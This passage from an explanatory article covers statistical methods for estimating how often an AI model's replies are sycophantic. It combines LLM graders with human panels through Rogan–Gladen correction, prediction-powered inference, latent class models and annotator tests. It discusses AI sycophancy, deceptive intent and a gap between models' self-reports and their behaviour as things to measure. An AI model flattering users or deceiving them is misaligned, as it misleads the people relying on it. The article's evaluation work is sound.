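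$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the flagged rate among $N$ replies, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the sensitivity and specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of replies that the panel flagged and passed. In the example, the margin of error is 3.2 points, wider than the 2.5 points from the panel alone, so an evaluator would get a more precise answer by ignoring the grader.

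Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction is worth using. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%, and at least about 93% when it is 9%. They tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and none met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark.

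### Adding the average gap

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator takes the grader's rate on all the replies and adds the average gap between the panel and the grader on the replies that both judged:

$$12\% + (9\% - 13\%) = 8\%$$

(Strictly, the first figure should leave out the 500 replies that the panel judged, but this changes the result by only 0.05 points.) The method also works for scores on a scale. If $f$ is the grader's verdict and $Y$ the panel's, each counting as 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, the variance of the estimate is

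$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}$$

where $n$ is the number of replies with both readings and $N$ the number with only the grader's. The panel alone would give $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. When $N$ is large, the grader therefore saves human labels if the gaps vary less than the panel's verdicts do.

In the example, the gaps vary almost as much as the panel's verdicts, with variances of 0.074 and 0.082, so the margin of error is still about 2.5 points. Agreement of 92.4% is too low to narrow it much, because the grader and the panel still disagree on 7.6% of the replies, nearly as many as the 9% that the panel flags.

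A tuned version of the method gives the grader less weight:

$$\text{panel's rate} + \lambda \times (\text{grader's rate on all replies} - \text{grader's rate on the 500})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a suitable $\lambda$ guarantees a variance no higher than with human labels alone. The best value here is about 0.5, which gives these results:

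| Method | Estimated rate | Margin of error | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 12.0% | ±0.6 points | Grader |
| Panel alone | 9.0% | ±2.5 points | Panel |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.6% | ±3.2 points | Panel |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.0% | ±2.5 points | Panel |
| Tuned version | 8.5% | ±2.0 points | Panel |

With the tuned version, 500 human judgments are as informative as about 800 without a grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this version is the most precise of the three corrections in large samples of yes-or-no verdicts.

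Another test applied the corrections to Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. It kept the human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons (41 to 49 votes) and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to grade the rest. For some combinations of grader and models, the uncorrected grader's 90% confidence interval did not contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits. The tuned correction's interval contained it about 90% of the time and averaged 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

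But by the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval only about 23 to 26 points wide, so these graders don't seem to have saved any labels. The graders were weak. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing would give 1.

All three corrections treat the panel as correct, so any bias in the panel passes straight into the estimate. If the panel had missed 15 sycophantic replies among the 500, the sample's true rate would be 12%, and prediction-powered inference should have given 11% instead of 8%. Having the grader read more replies wouldn't reveal the panel's error.

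A subtler problem arises when the panel has seen the grader's verdicts. In the earlier example, such a panel flagged 11% of the sample instead of 9%, which raises the estimate from 8% to 12% + (11% − 13%) = 10%. The estimate's margin of error falls to 1.8 points, but only because the panel copied some of the grader's verdicts.

### Using the same labels for another model

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to reuse the panel's 500 judgments when the developer releases a new model. With prediction-powered inference, this works only if the average gap between panel and grader is the same for both models. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the grader's sensitivity and specificity must be the same for both.

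Suppose the 500 replies had come from an older model that was sycophantic 20% of the time. With the same error rates, the grader would have flagged 21.1% of them, a gap of −1.1 points. Adding that gap to the new model's 12% gives 10.9%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 7.6%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But if the labels come from a random sample of the replies under study, as in the original example, the tuned method is better.

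The grader's error rates may also change from one model to the next. The automatic coder for the Southland *r*, for example, would report a true rate of 30% as 18% for women and 26% for men. Correcting each figure with the error rates for that gender gives 30% for both. Correcting both with the men's error rates gives 16% for women and 30% for men, which widens the false gap from 8 percentage points to 14.

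Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case among AI models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, but the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models widened that deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The tuned method, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the actual gap.

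This happened because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures a grader's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A grader that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This grader scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a low value magnifies every error. Checking J for each model would have given a warning in this case. But on mathematics questions, where J looked acceptable and the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction still produced a false difference of about 9 points.

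Speech researchers face the same problem with software that analyses long recordings of children's surroundings. In *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing*, Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues (2025) showed that the software's mistakes can significantly distort estimates of how strongly two things are related. They modelled the speech and the software's errors together, which could recover unbiased estimates, but they warn that this method isn't foolproof.

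### How many human labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on all such corrections for yes-or-no verdicts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the 500-reply table, $\rho^2$ is 0.39, so combining the panel's 500 judgments with the grader's scores can give an estimate no more precise than about 820 panel judgments would give alone, however many replies the grader scores.

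The limit is stricter when the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Dorner and colleagues proved that $\rho^2$ then can't exceed one half, so the grader helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

A grader's accuracy alone doesn't show how useful it is. Suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a grader judges 90% of the 1,000 correctly. If the grader catches 50 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, combining its verdicts with 500 human labels gives an estimate at most as precise as about 620 human labels would give alone. If it catches all 100 wrong answers and rejects 100 right ones, the combined estimate is at most as precise as one from 900 human labels.

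An uncorrected grader can even rank better models lower. Suppose a grader answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models against its own answers. A model that gets those 84 and 6 more right should score 90, but it matches the grader on 94. A better model that gets those 84 and 12 more right should score 96, but it matches the grader on only 88.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench conversations. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below two. Having the grader give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used, so the limit still applies whenever a developer grades a new model with one that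 is no better at the task.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. That may be true of some kinds of sycophancy, since a grader with a list of established facts can easily spot a reply that endorses a false claim. In the invented example, the grader is right slightly more often (92.4%) than the model's replies are acceptable (91%), so the limit isn't strict, but the actual gain is still only about 1.6.

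### Treating both readings as fallible

Latent class models treat the truth about each reply as unobserved and estimate it together with the error rates of the grader and the panel, without using either reading as the reference. Dawid and Skene published such a model for groups of raters in 1979, and Hui and Walter published one for two medical tests in 1980.

With replies from one model, there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the true rate. The table has four cells, but only three are free because they must add up to 500, so infinitely many answers fit. Adding replies from a second model with a different true rate supplies three more free cells and only one more unknown. That makes six of each, which is enough to solve for all the unknowns. Suppose the counts are:

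| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 36 | 108 |
| Only the grader flags | 29 | 41 |
| Only the panel flags | 9 | 17 |
| Neither flags | 426 | 334 |

In the solution, the true rates in the two samples are 9.9% and 29.8%. The grader's sensitivity is 89% and its specificity is 95%; the panel's are 81% and 99%. A mirror-image solution also fits, but it makes both measures worse than guessing. The grader looks better than it did with the panel as the reference, because some of its apparent false alarms now count as cases that the panel missed. Putting its new error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated true rate of 8.7% for the first model's 10,000 replies.

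This result depends on three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out for veterinary tests. The true rates must differ between the two populations, each measure must have the same error rates in both, and the errors must be independent given the truth. Independence means that if someone knew whether a reply was sycophantic, learning the grader's verdict wouldn't help them predict the panel's. Because there are six unknowns and only six free cells, these assumptions can't be tested with the same data.

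Errors are often not independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons: tests may work in similar ways, and all may detect severe cases more easily. Both could apply to sycophancy, since people and graders can spot gushing praise more easily than tactful agreement.

The model can't correct for sycophantic replies that both the panel and the grader miss. Suppose a third of sycophantic replies are so tactful that neither can tell them from acceptable ones. The true rates would then be about 15% and 45%, but the counts in the table would be the same, and so would the model's estimates of 9.9% and 29.8%.

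A grader and a human panel are likely to share blind spots when the grader was trained on human preferences. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes graders trained to predict human evaluations and notes that human evaluators have biases, such as deference to authority. A grader that reproduces those biases will tend to make the same mistakes as the panel.

Adding more graders doesn't solve the problem, because they share mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that $k$ correlated ones are worth gives

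$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

for nine graders. Running one grader several times is no substitute either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated in every set-up it examined, and that a simple latent class model then becomes both biased and overconfident.

Sycophancy also comes in degrees, while these models usually sort replies into classes. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the Dawid–Skene model is wrong for an underlying quality that is continuous, so its estimates settle on the closest approximation the model allows instead of the true description, even with more data.

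An evaluator can drop the independence assumption entirely. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does this because language models share so much training data and so many training methods, and it obtains a range of possible rates. A range is less satisfying than a single rate but represents the uncertainty more accurately. An evaluator who wants a single figure could still fit a latent class model, then recalculate the estimate with different amounts of shared error to see how much it changes.

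### When a grader can replace a rater

Sometimes an evaluator wants individual labels, not an overall rate, and has to decide whether a grader can supply them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, check whether the grader or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters.
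2. Work out how often the grader does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's figure, because human labels cost more. The grader wins if its own figure is still significantly higher.
4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

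The researchers tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one combination passed. An evaluator who tries that many combinations should retest the winner on new items, since it may have passed by luck.

The allowance makes the basic test too lenient for rare behaviours. A rater who flags 9% of replies differs from a grader that never flags anything only on those replies, so the rater can agree with the other raters better than the grader does on at most 9% of replies. With an allowance of 10 points, this useless grader would pass if the sample were large enough. Calderon and colleagues provide a version of the test for unbalanced labels, which a sycophancy evaluation would need.

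The original test requires the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly drawing a few human ratings for each item and swapping one of them for the grader's. The grader passes if agreement within the mixed groups isn't meaningfully lower than within the all-human groups. Language models passed in about half of the real cases. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task, so an evaluator can't assume that a grader that passed on one task will pass on another.

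Both tests use other raters as the standard, so a grader can pass by sharing their biases. A grader that passes can also get the overall rate wrong, so an evaluator who wants to report a rate still needs one of the corrections.

### One number or two

Fiedler advises evaluators who report results based on graders to state whether a figure is raw or corrected, which correction they used and where the human labels came from. They should also report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and say which sources of chance variation those intervals cover. When comparing models, they should report how much J differs between them. If these checks look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than switching to whichever correction gives the most favourable answer. Kappa can't replace these figures because none of the corrections can be calculated from it alone.

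A single corrected rate makes sense when the panel and the grader are meant to measure the same property, the panel is a defensible reference, and the panel judged a random sample of the replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. Labels from a review of only the disputed replies aren't enough, because that review misses the mistakes that the panel and the grader share.

When the readings measure different properties, the evaluator should publish both. In METR's study of AI-written code, about 58% of the patches passed the tests, and maintainers would have accepted about 33%, a figure corrected for noise. A rate between the two would measure neither how often the code passes tests nor how often maintainers would accept it.

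Keeping the figures separate is also better when they lead to different conclusions and nobody knows why. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared what models report about themselves with ratings of their behaviour. Automated graders' ratings tended to match the self-reports, but human ratings of the same samples didn't. Length, formatting and enthusiastic wording did not explain the difference. Correcting the graders' ratings towards the human ones would have hidden this difference, and a reader who saw only the graders' ratings would have thought the self-reports were accurate.

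For a hidden property such as an intention to deceive, there is no trustworthy reference on which to base the corrections, so an evaluator should again report the readings separately. Publishing the four counts as well helps in every case, because a reader who trusts the grader more than the panel can redo the calculation from 36, 29, 9 and 426, but not from the 8.5% rate alone.
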